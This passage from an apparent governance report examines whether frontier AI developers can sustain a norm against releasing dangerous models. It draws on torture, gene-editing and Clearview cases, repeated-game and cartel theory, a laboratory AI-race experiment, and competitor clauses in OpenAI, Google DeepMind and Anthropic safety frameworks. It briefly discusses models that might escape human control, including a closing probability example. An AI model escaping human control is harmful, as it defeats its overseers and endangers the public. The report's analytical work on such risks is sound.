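Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that writers on norm death rely too much on compliance as a measure, since it rises and falls. They see norms as parts of larger structures that help them recover, and argue that people modify or replace norms far more often than they abandon them. A large body of human rights law supports the torture ban. The norm against dangerous AI releases has only voluntary commitments and a few recent laws to support it, so its ability to recover is less certain.

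Schmidt and Sikkink offer the most detailed evidence, and it is mixed. No state withdrew from the torture treaties. After 2000, 26 countries formally objected when others tried to join the convention with reservations that would have left it with little force, whereas such objections had been rare before. The number of states that had given UN human rights investigators a standing invitation to visit rose from two in 1999 to 117 by 2017. But the reported level of torture worldwide stayed roughly flat.

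In the forty countries whose governments actively helped the CIA, however, torture became worse after 2001, though their records had previously been similar to those of other countries. Schmidt and Sikkink think these governments took the collaboration as permission. When an American official complained about detentions in The Gambia in 2006, the speaker of its parliament answered by comparing them to Guantanamo Bay. The forty were not a random sample, so something else they had in common may explain part of the change. Torture did not become worse in the democracies among them, which Schmidt and Sikkink link to officials' fear of prosecution. That fear had some basis. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a suspect in Milan, though the United States did not hold its own officials to account.

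The two sides are partly measuring different things. Kutz looks at American policy and opinion, where the norm clearly lost ground, while the more optimistic scholars look at the international rule, which survived and became more exact. After a violation of the release norm, most of the industry might likewise reaffirm it while the violator, its suppliers and its commercial partners grow used to ignoring it.

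### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that twin girls had already been born. He had altered the CCR5 gene in the embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, since the changes could cause unforeseen harm and pass to later generations.

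The reaction began within hours. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter denouncing the experiment, and the organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong, where He spoke three days later, called it irresponsible. He defended the work as a response to a medical need. Critics answered that doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV without editing the embryo's genes. He lost this application dispute almost completely.

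He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited embryo a crime from March 2021, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry called them premature. The next international summit, in 2023, declared the practice unacceptable "at this time".

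Those last three words left room for a challenge. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would work towards correcting disease-causing genes in embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both presented themselves as careful researchers, unlike He Jiankui, and neither claimed to have started a pregnancy. But they dispute the norm itself, because they regard embryo editing as a legitimate aim of medicine once it is safe. In May of that year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year moratorium. The norm had remained strong after its first violation, but it had not yet been tested by pressure from investors.

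### Clearview AI and face search

Large technology companies once avoided offering a tool that would identify any stranger from a photograph. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built such technology and withheld it. Facebook tested an app that recognised its own employees through a phone camera but never released it. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may have influenced both companies as much as principle did.

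Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, had no such reputation to protect. It copied photographs from social networks and other websites without permission, built a search engine for faces and sold access to the police. When *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, it had more than three billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its tool in the previous year. Clearview did not share the larger companies' restraint, which had left the market open.

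Google, Facebook and others demanded that Clearview stop copying their users' pictures, and regulators and civil liberties groups took action in several countries. These efforts limited whom Clearview could serve. It left Canada in 2020 while privacy authorities there were investigating it. In 2022 it settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. The European Union went further and banned the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases from February 2025.

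Clearview's core business survived. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the European Union and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. Its database grew to more than 50 billion images. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview. The company could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake, which means they now gain if it prospers. Another face search engine, PimEyes, is open to the public.

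### Conditions for strengthening

Four conditions help to separate these outcomes.

| Condition | Torture by the United States | He Jiankui | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, near-unanimous condemnation | Slow, then broad among allies | Yes | Broad, but police forces remained customers |
| An authority able to punish | Over some partner states, hardly over the United States | Yes | Partly in the United States, barely in Europe |
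| Low profit from the breach | Disputed intelligence value | Yes, until investors arrived | No |
| An act that others can stop or undo | They could stop the practice but not undo the harm | The edits are permanent, but each new birth needs another clinic | A court could order deletion, but none has deleted the whole database |

Condemnation mattered most when it came from people whose cooperation the violator needed. He Jiankui could not continue without a university, a hospital and colleagues. Clearview did not need the approval of Google or privacy regulators as long as police departments paid for its service. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model is much more vulnerable to objections from its cloud provider, large customers or senior researchers than to objections from rivals alone.

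Punishment worked where the authority could reach the violator. Europe's fines against Clearview were larger than He's fine, but He was in China and Clearview was outside Europe. The threat of punishment also influenced people who had not yet done anything wrong, including the European officials who kept their distance from the CIA. That effect may matter more than the penalty, because it influences developers who are deciding whether to follow the first violator.

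The last condition needs some care, since the edits to the twins' genes cannot be reversed either. He's violation could be contained because it gave nobody else the means to repeat it. Every new attempt would require skilled staff, embryos and willing parents, and authorities could intervene at any of these points. They can likewise contain a dangerous model that a company hosts, but once a model's weights are public, condemnation can only deter the next release.

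### Reasoning from a few chosen cases

These four conditions are an interpretation of three episodes, which are too few to show which conditions matter or whether all four are needed. The conditions also tend to occur together. He Jiankui faced fast condemnation, a strong state and little prospect of profit all at once, so his case cannot show the effect of any one of them alone. Lesch and colleagues say their own comparison of torture and the ICC illustrates an argument that still needs testing.

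Looking only at famous violations probably makes strengthening seem more common than it is. The torture, He Jiankui and Clearview cases are well known because reporters exposed them and institutions reacted, whereas a breach that everyone ignored would rarely be studied. The conclusion also depends on when the norm is assessed. The norm against embryo editing looked weaker in 2025 than in 2021, while the norm against torture looked stronger in 2009 than in 2004.

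States and scientists also differ from AI companies in ways that could change the result. A government can be condemned for decades and still take part in international proceedings, as the United States did in Geneva, while a start-up may be sold or go bankrupt before a regulator finishes its inquiry. The torture ban had half a century of law behind it when the United States challenged it, whereas the release norm dates only from 2023. The few companies that would have to condemn a violation are also competing with the violator for customers.

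## Whether a few developers can hold one another to a norm

Frontier developers compete for customers, but they have a reason to enforce a norm on one another because they expect to keep meeting in the same market. A company that gains from a reckless release this year may lose more later if its rivals stop holding back too. Game theorists analyse this trade-off with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. Most of the real-world evidence comes from cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Although a cartel harms the public and a release norm protects it, both require each company to give up an immediate gain on condition that the others do the same.

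### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two developers decide in each period whether to keep the release norm or break it. If both keep it, each earns R. If both break it, each earns a lower amount, P. If only one breaks it, that developer earns T, which is higher than R, and the other earns the least of the four amounts. With only one period, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each developer earns more by breaking the norm whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both keep it than that both break it.

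When developers interact repeatedly, each can threaten to retaliate if the other breaks the norm. Under a permanent-retaliation strategy, a developer follows the norm until its rival breaks it, then breaks it in every later period. Whether this threat deters a violation depends on δ (delta), the weight a developer places on the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

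A developer that keeps the norm earns R in every period, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from breaking the norm. The bottom is that gain plus the amount the violator then loses in each later period.

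| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival responds after one period | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The rival needs two periods to detect the violation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The violator wins most of the market | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

Slow detection lets the violator earn T twice, so δ² rather than δ has to reach 0.5, which means δ has to reach about 0.71. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same thresholds of 0.5 and 0.71 for two companies that sell an identical product at a high price. A near winner-take-all prize also raises the threshold, even if the rival responds at once, because it increases the temptation without increasing the later losses.

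These thresholds are fairly easy to meet if interest rates are the only reason to discount the future. A δ of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25% per period, and a period here may be only a few months. But a company running out of money may care much more about this quarter than the next. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a study of international cartels, found that changes in individual companies' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not.

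Developers may also discount the future because they expect the race to end. If δ is 0.9 but there is a 20% chance each period that one developer will win for good, the next period's weight falls to 0.72. That would sustain restraint with T at 5 but not with T at 11. Ivaldi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about innovations that drive a rival out of the market. Their threshold of 0.5 rises to 0.625 if such an innovation has a 20% chance of arriving each period, and if the chance is above 50%, no amount of patience is enough. If the developers knew which release would settle the race, the threat of punishment would fail completely. Nobody could punish a violation at the last release, so both developers would expect one there. They would then have nothing to lose by violating the norm at the release before it, and so on back to the first.

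A high enough δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. A developer that expects its rival to break the norm in every period does best by breaking it too, however patient it is. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory does not predict which of these outcomes an industry will settle on. Public commitments may be useful even without penalties, because they give each developer some reason to expect restraint from the others.

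### What a small group changes

When there are only a few frontier developers, each can watch all the others and expects to deal with them again. They also have fewer views to reconcile about what the norm requires. Even an agreement that everyone accepts is harder to keep in a larger group. In a price agreement, for example, a company that undercuts the agreed price takes customers from all its rivals, while its own share of the joint profit is smaller when there are more companies. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, n companies can sustain the agreed price only if they value a dollar of profit in the next period at 1 − 1/n dollars or more today. That threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four, the number of American companies contending for the lead in AI.

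But each violation is also larger in a small group. If there are only four developers, one violation means a quarter of the group has broken the norm, and customers may be able to switch to a far more capable product. Major releases are also infrequent, so each one is worth a lot and any response may come late. The US government has used the same effect against collusion among vaccine makers. It bought vaccines in bulk, which made each contract more valuable and the next one more distant, so a supplier had more to gain by undercutting its rivals and less reason to fear their response.

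Developers also differ in how much retaliation can hurt them. A company with a better product or lower costs has less to fear from a price war, and a developer with a clear technical lead may similarly doubt that its rivals' releases could hurt it much. Outsiders weaken every developer's incentive to keep to the norm, because an existing company loses less by provoking its rivals if a newcomer is likely to take the profits anyway. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, a 50% chance each period that an outsider will enter and compete the profits away raises the threshold for two companies from 0.5 to 0.67. Chinese developers that publish capable open-weight models put this kind of pressure on the American leaders.

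Evidence from real cartels suggests that entry is a greater danger than the formula's focus on cheating implies. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Entry by outsiders and disagreements over how to adapt the deal to new conditions ended cartels more often than cheating did. AI capabilities change quickly, so developers would have to renegotiate what counts as an adequate safeguard far more often than most cartels renegotiate a price.

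Companies that never discuss their restraint seem to sustain it only in very small groups. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, examined mergers in which the European Commission feared unspoken coordination. The Commission rarely found this danger, and when it did, the market usually had two companies of similar size. Davies and Olczak (2008) report similar results from laboratory experiments, whereas a sample of prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very different sizes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the merger cases show what regulators believed and the cartels are those that prosecutors caught. But it implies that four unequal AI developers will struggle to sustain a norm by watching one another without talking. They would probably need to talk, share test results and settle disagreements, which is harder now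 that a lawsuit has accused several of them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### Ending cooperation that nobody broke

The permanent-retaliation strategy works as described only if developers can tell when a rival has broken the norm. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied companies that cannot tell when a rival has cheated. Each company in their model promises to limit its output but sees only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced or that demand has fallen. The companies choose a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before restricting output again.

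Price wars then break out from time to time "without any firm defecting". In the model, the companies know that low demand is to blame, because each can work out that the others had no incentive to cheat. They start a price war anyway because overproducing would become safe if they ever let a low price pass. In Green and Porter's example, an industry sets prices weekly, and each week there is a 2.5% chance that the price falls below the trigger. The industry would have a ten-week price war about once a year, close to estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s.

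AI developers have a similar problem because they can see that a rival has released a model, but not everything its tests found or how well its safeguards work. If criminals use the model in a major cyberattack, rivals may not know whether the developer was careless or the attackers were unusually skilled. Suppose that each quarter has a 5% chance of an incident that rivals mistake for a violation, and that they respond by retaliating permanently. Even if every developer keeps the norm, their cooperation has only a 36% chance of lasting five years.

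Temporary retaliation would let developers recover from a mistake, but it has to last long enough to cancel the gain from a real violation. If each developer receives R = 3 per period when all comply and P = 1 during retaliation, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, retaliation must last two periods when the payoff from a violation, T, is 5, and six when T is 11. The more a developer can gain by breaking the norm, the more everyone loses when a false alarm triggers retaliation.

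Better information is preferable to longer punishment. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels preferred monitoring to price wars and invested in it, for example through regular reports to one another or to a third party. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's test results could monitor AI releases in a similar way. Developers would then have less reason to treat every incident as proof that a rival had cheated.

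### Retaliation that repeats the harm

All of these strategies punish a violation by copying it. That makes some sense for a cartel, because a price war hurts the cheater and benefits customers. But if AI developers retaliate by releasing dangerous models, they cause the harm that the norm exists to prevent. In a group of four, if retaliation were permanent, one inadequate release would lead to four in every later period.

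In the formula, the deterrent grows stronger when joint violation is more harmful to the developers. If P, the payoff from joint violation, falls from 1 to −3 while T stays at 5 and R at 3, the lowest δ that sustains restraint drops from 0.5 to 0.25. But the threat to violate the norm in return deters rivals only if they believe it. A developer that takes the danger seriously would not want to carry it out, and one that does so readily may have wanted an excuse to release. Competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, come close to putting the threat in writing.

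Retaliation may not hold a group together. According to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to break up, while those with an agreed plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to. Cartels already in trouble probably have more reason to retaliate, so retaliation may be a symptom of that trouble as well as a cause of the breakup. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that AI developers could maintain a norm by repeatedly punishing one another.

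A company may hold back even without the threat of retaliation, because a disaster could ruin it along with everyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this possibility, after the heads of several American AI companies backed calls in September 2026 to slow the development of capabilities. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop capabilities while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

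Companies race when the risk of disaster is low and keep pace with safety research, out of self-interest, when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so it matters what the companies expect of each other. Two equally advanced companies do at least as well by pacing as by racing when the effective annual risk of disaster is at least as high as the extra annual profit growth from racing. If their profits would grow by 20% a year when both race and 10% when both pace, the risk has to reach roughly 10% a year before pacing does as well as racing, which is an alarming level for everyone else to live with. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would slow down sooner if they also cared about losses to society.

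Fudenberg and Koh's model concerns the speed of development, but the reasoning also applies to releases that endanger the developers themselves. Mutual restraint offers less protection against releases whose victims are mostly other people, such as an AI model that helps criminals attack hospitals. In their analysis, pacing was also harder to sustain when companies could hide new capabilities until deployment, because a company could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

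### Penalties for the violator alone

Penalising the violator while everyone else keeps the norm avoids the retaliation problem. The companies in Green and Porter's model cannot do this because they all sell the same product at one market price, so a price war hurts every seller. Some industries have found more selective methods. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted company's vessels. AI developers are easier to tell apart than sellers of an identical product. Customers can cancel contracts with a single developer, researchers can refuse to work there, and a court can fine it, without anyone else releasing a dangerous model.

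The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the temptation and the odds of enforcement. Suppose a violator faces a probability q of losing an amount F in the next period, while its rivals continue to hold back. The penalty deters a single violation if δqF ≥ T − R. With δ = 0.9 and an even chance of punishment, F has to be at least 4.4 when T is 5 and R is 3, or about one and a half periods of ordinary earnings. When T is 11, F has to be at least 17.8, or almost six periods of earnings. A critical news story might cost some companies the smaller amount, but it is unlikely to cost them the larger one.

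Selective penalties create a new temptation, however, which is to let others impose them, because whoever punishes a developer also loses something. A cloud provider that drops a reckless developer loses revenue, and a rival that criticises the developer may face scrutiny of its own record. The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), using a computer simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. Players could punish those who broke a norm, but doing so lowered their own scores, and under those conditions a norm did not reliably take hold.

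Axelrod's solution was a metanorm, a norm that people should punish those who fail to punish violations. Suppose a cloud provider would lose 1 by dropping a violator, but its other customers would make it lose 2 for keeping the violator. The provider then loses less by dropping the violator. An investor who funds a reckless developer, or a safety organisation that excuses one, could face the same kind of pressure.

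*The evolution of metanorms* (2009) repeated Axelrod's simulation and generally supported the result. Axelrod had speculated that a metanorm would work only if people's readiness to punish violators was linked to their readiness to punish bystanders, but the replication found that this link was unnecessary. Metanorms failed between groups with unequal power, however, unless a more elaborate system of sanctions backed them. This is a serious limitation for AI, where a leading developer may be too valuable a customer or supplier for others to confront. Rivals that jointly shunned a company for dealing with a violator would also risk looking like a cartel, so customers, employees and independent organisations are better placed than developers to enforce a metanorm.

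### An AI race in the laboratory

Formal models can show which threats would work on calculating companies, but not how people respond when a rival cuts corners on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied this with volunteers recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

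Unsafe development also paid more in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, they split it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

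Two players who both choose Unsafe earn more in a round than two who both choose Safe, so the round payoffs alone do not form a prisoner's dilemma. Only the risk of a setback makes restraint worthwhile. In an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 with a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Participants in the two riskier groups therefore had good reason to choose Safe together, but they still chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

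The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. People behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of rounds.

The more striking results come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. Among participants who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This is consistent with research on conditional cooperation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a different model, which allowed for some pairs being less safe than others overall, the odds were only about 1.3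 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these associations do not isolate the effect of a rival's last move.

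### From two players to several companies

The experiment left out most of what could sustain a real norm. The players were anonymous, could not talk and had no reputation to protect. They could respond to an unsafe rival only by becoming unsafe themselves. Their behaviour is therefore best read as evidence of what happens when retaliation in kind is the only sanction available.

Other differences make the experiment look too optimistic. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in the decision. Companies may be even less careful with risks that fall on others. The players also had only a few pounds at stake in a session of about 20 minutes, and they had no investors demanding growth.

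A developer with three rivals may see one break the norm and two keep it, and a two-player game cannot show which example will influence it more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the race to as many as five players, but used AI agents instead of people. The rate of unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew, and the pattern varied from one AI model to another. Some agents could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. These results are weak evidence of how company executives would behave, but they give reason not to assume that a result for two players simply becomes stronger or weaker with four.

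## Company policies that let safeguards fall when a rival's do

Several frontier developers' safety frameworks include competitor clauses, which describe how the company may respond if a rival breaks the release norm. In the repeated game, a developer breaks the norm to punish a rival. A company that uses a competitor clause argues instead that its own caution no longer makes the world much safer. The two responses may look the same to a rival deciding whether to break the norm.

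*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), an analysis from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found provisions that explicitly or implicitly let a company lower its safeguards when a rival does at six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

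All six companies (Google on behalf of DeepMind) had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to hold back a model with intolerable risks, with no exception for what rivals do. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, so it can make that level depend on what rivals do.

Meta's framework comes close to letting safeguards fall when a rival's do. Under its "uniquely enable" wording, a model may no longer count as critical once a rival has released something equally dangerous, even if nobody at Meta decides to lower a safeguard. Microsoft compares its models with the tools already available, including open-weight models, so another developer's release could affect its assessment too.

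### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added a competitor clause to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025; the first version, published in 2023, had none. The clause applies when a rival develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, so an unreleased model could trigger it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area of capability if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

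The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025), but a less prominent passage in the same framework may matter as much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, without any formal adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but only the competitor clause requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

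The April 2025 text seems to have remained in force well into 2026. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. The revision was still to come in August 2026, when the company had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

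OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It would have to announce any adjustment, and its August account of changes to its safeguards lists only additions, including a two-week pause in part of its training.

### What Google DeepMind removed and kept

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this made the whole framework conditional on other companies adopting comparable policies, so Google DeepMind could set it aside even if no rival had released a dangerous model.

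Google DeepMind deleted those words from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It kept the reasoning that led up to them, which is that some safeguards protect society effectively only if every relevant organisation provides similar protection.

Google DeepMind has since made the comparison with rivals part of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, most clearly in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). When a model has reached a threshold for misuse, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that the marginal risk of its own release is "likely low". It may also treat the security around a model's weights as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

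In this passage, Google DeepMind does not adopt OpenAI's two main conditions, which are to announce when a rival's weak safeguards influenced a decision and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework looks less conditional since the company deleted the February sentence, but another developer's violation can still lower the safeguards Google DeepMind requires of itself, and outsiders may not find out.

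For models that could automate AI research, the company's criteria for safeguards at release do not mention rivals' models. This exception is sensible because such a model might escape human control, and another company's dangerous model does not make that any less likely.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally had a narrow emergency exception, but its strictest safeguards now depend on what the rest of the industry does.

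| Period | When rivals' conduct matters | What Anthropic may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult government authorities |
| From October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
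| From February 2026 | Whenever the strictest industry-wide measures are at issue | Continue without those measures | Explain the comparison with rivals; the board and a separate trust must approve if it plays a major role |

Until February 2026, Anthropic had also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with a list of measures that the company expects to take whatever others do, and a list of stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

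The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promises mostly for models more capable than those it had in early 2026. For models that could help a person with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic still promises at least the protections it introduced in May 2025, which include filters on dangerous requests. It also expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry on these models. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection that would hold even against attackers backed by the most capable states, but its own plan for them consists mainly of security research, closer monitoring, testing and published assessments.

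Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, most recently in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must include this explanation in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

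### Anthropic's promise to match restraint

A competitor clause can also raise safeguards, by committing a company to be as careful as its rivals. Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy describes three situations where the company would do more because of what others are doing, or because it is ahead of them.

In one situation, Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to doing so. It would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it had lost its lead. In another, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, again delaying if necessary. In the last, a competitor adopts a much better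 safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if, for example, it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The promise to match rivals' restraint therefore does not cover a model that is dangerous only because of its extensive knowledge of biology.

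The word "all" also matters. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models and two can show that they have contained the risk. If the third cannot, and Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, the appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's threshold for abandoning this commitment is a single competitor. That competitor may have followed the norm but kept its safety evidence private, which leaves Anthropic without the strong evidence it needs.

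OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has weaker ones, whereas Anthropic's promise to match its rivals takes effect only once it has evidence that they are careful. When companies know little about each other's models, OpenAI's rule therefore favours restraint more than Anthropic's, which favours freedom to proceed. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but the decision is left to its discretion.

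### The case for adjusting to rivals

Restraint by one developer may not reduce the total risk by much. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company's refusal may prevent little harm. Anthropic argues that restraint by careful companies could even make the world less safe. If they paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

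Safeguards also take time and money, though none of the frameworks lists competitive disadvantage as a reason for adjusting. Williams and colleagues think this concern is especially pressing in a "high-stakes, global technology race", as Holden Karnofsky called it in 2024 when writing about AI safety commitments.

Another argument is that staff may assess a model less honestly if their company cannot meet a rule without stopping work, because they have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Test results are often ambiguous, which makes that conclusion easy to defend. In its explanation of the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question.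 More powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

Some of the safeguards for later models also seemed out of reach. RAND, a research organisation, had judged its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Revising a rule openly at least lets critics see what has changed, unlike quietly redefining it, as American government lawyers did with the ban on torture.

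A company that writes its own rules can respond to almost any difficulty by relaxing them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic 2026). The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic explained that rushing tests makes them worse, which is reasonable, and the three-day delay did little harm. But a rival might conclude that companies can relax a requirement whenever it becomes inconvenient.

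### Three judgements about a rival's model

Even if the argument from total risk is right in principle, a company has to apply it to models it did not build. Williams and colleagues divide this into three judgements and explain why a company could get each one wrong.

The company first has to decide whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. This is hard even with its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may create a danger by lowering its own safeguards when the rival's model posed none.

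The company must next judge whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker. Developers keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot always infer them from a model's behaviour. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Since developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, they are unlikely to measure anyone else's accurately.

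Finally, the company has to judge whether weakening its own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged. For deliberate misuse, this would require at least the following:

- Criminals know that the rival's model can help them. They may instead be using a better-known model, which becomes more useful to them once its developer relaxes its safeguards.
- They can switch to the rival's model easily. An open-weight model, for instance, may take more computing power and technical skill than they have.
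- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely of the three, because models often have complementary strengths.

The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds victims whatever the first one does. A second model also adds to the risk of losing control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model.

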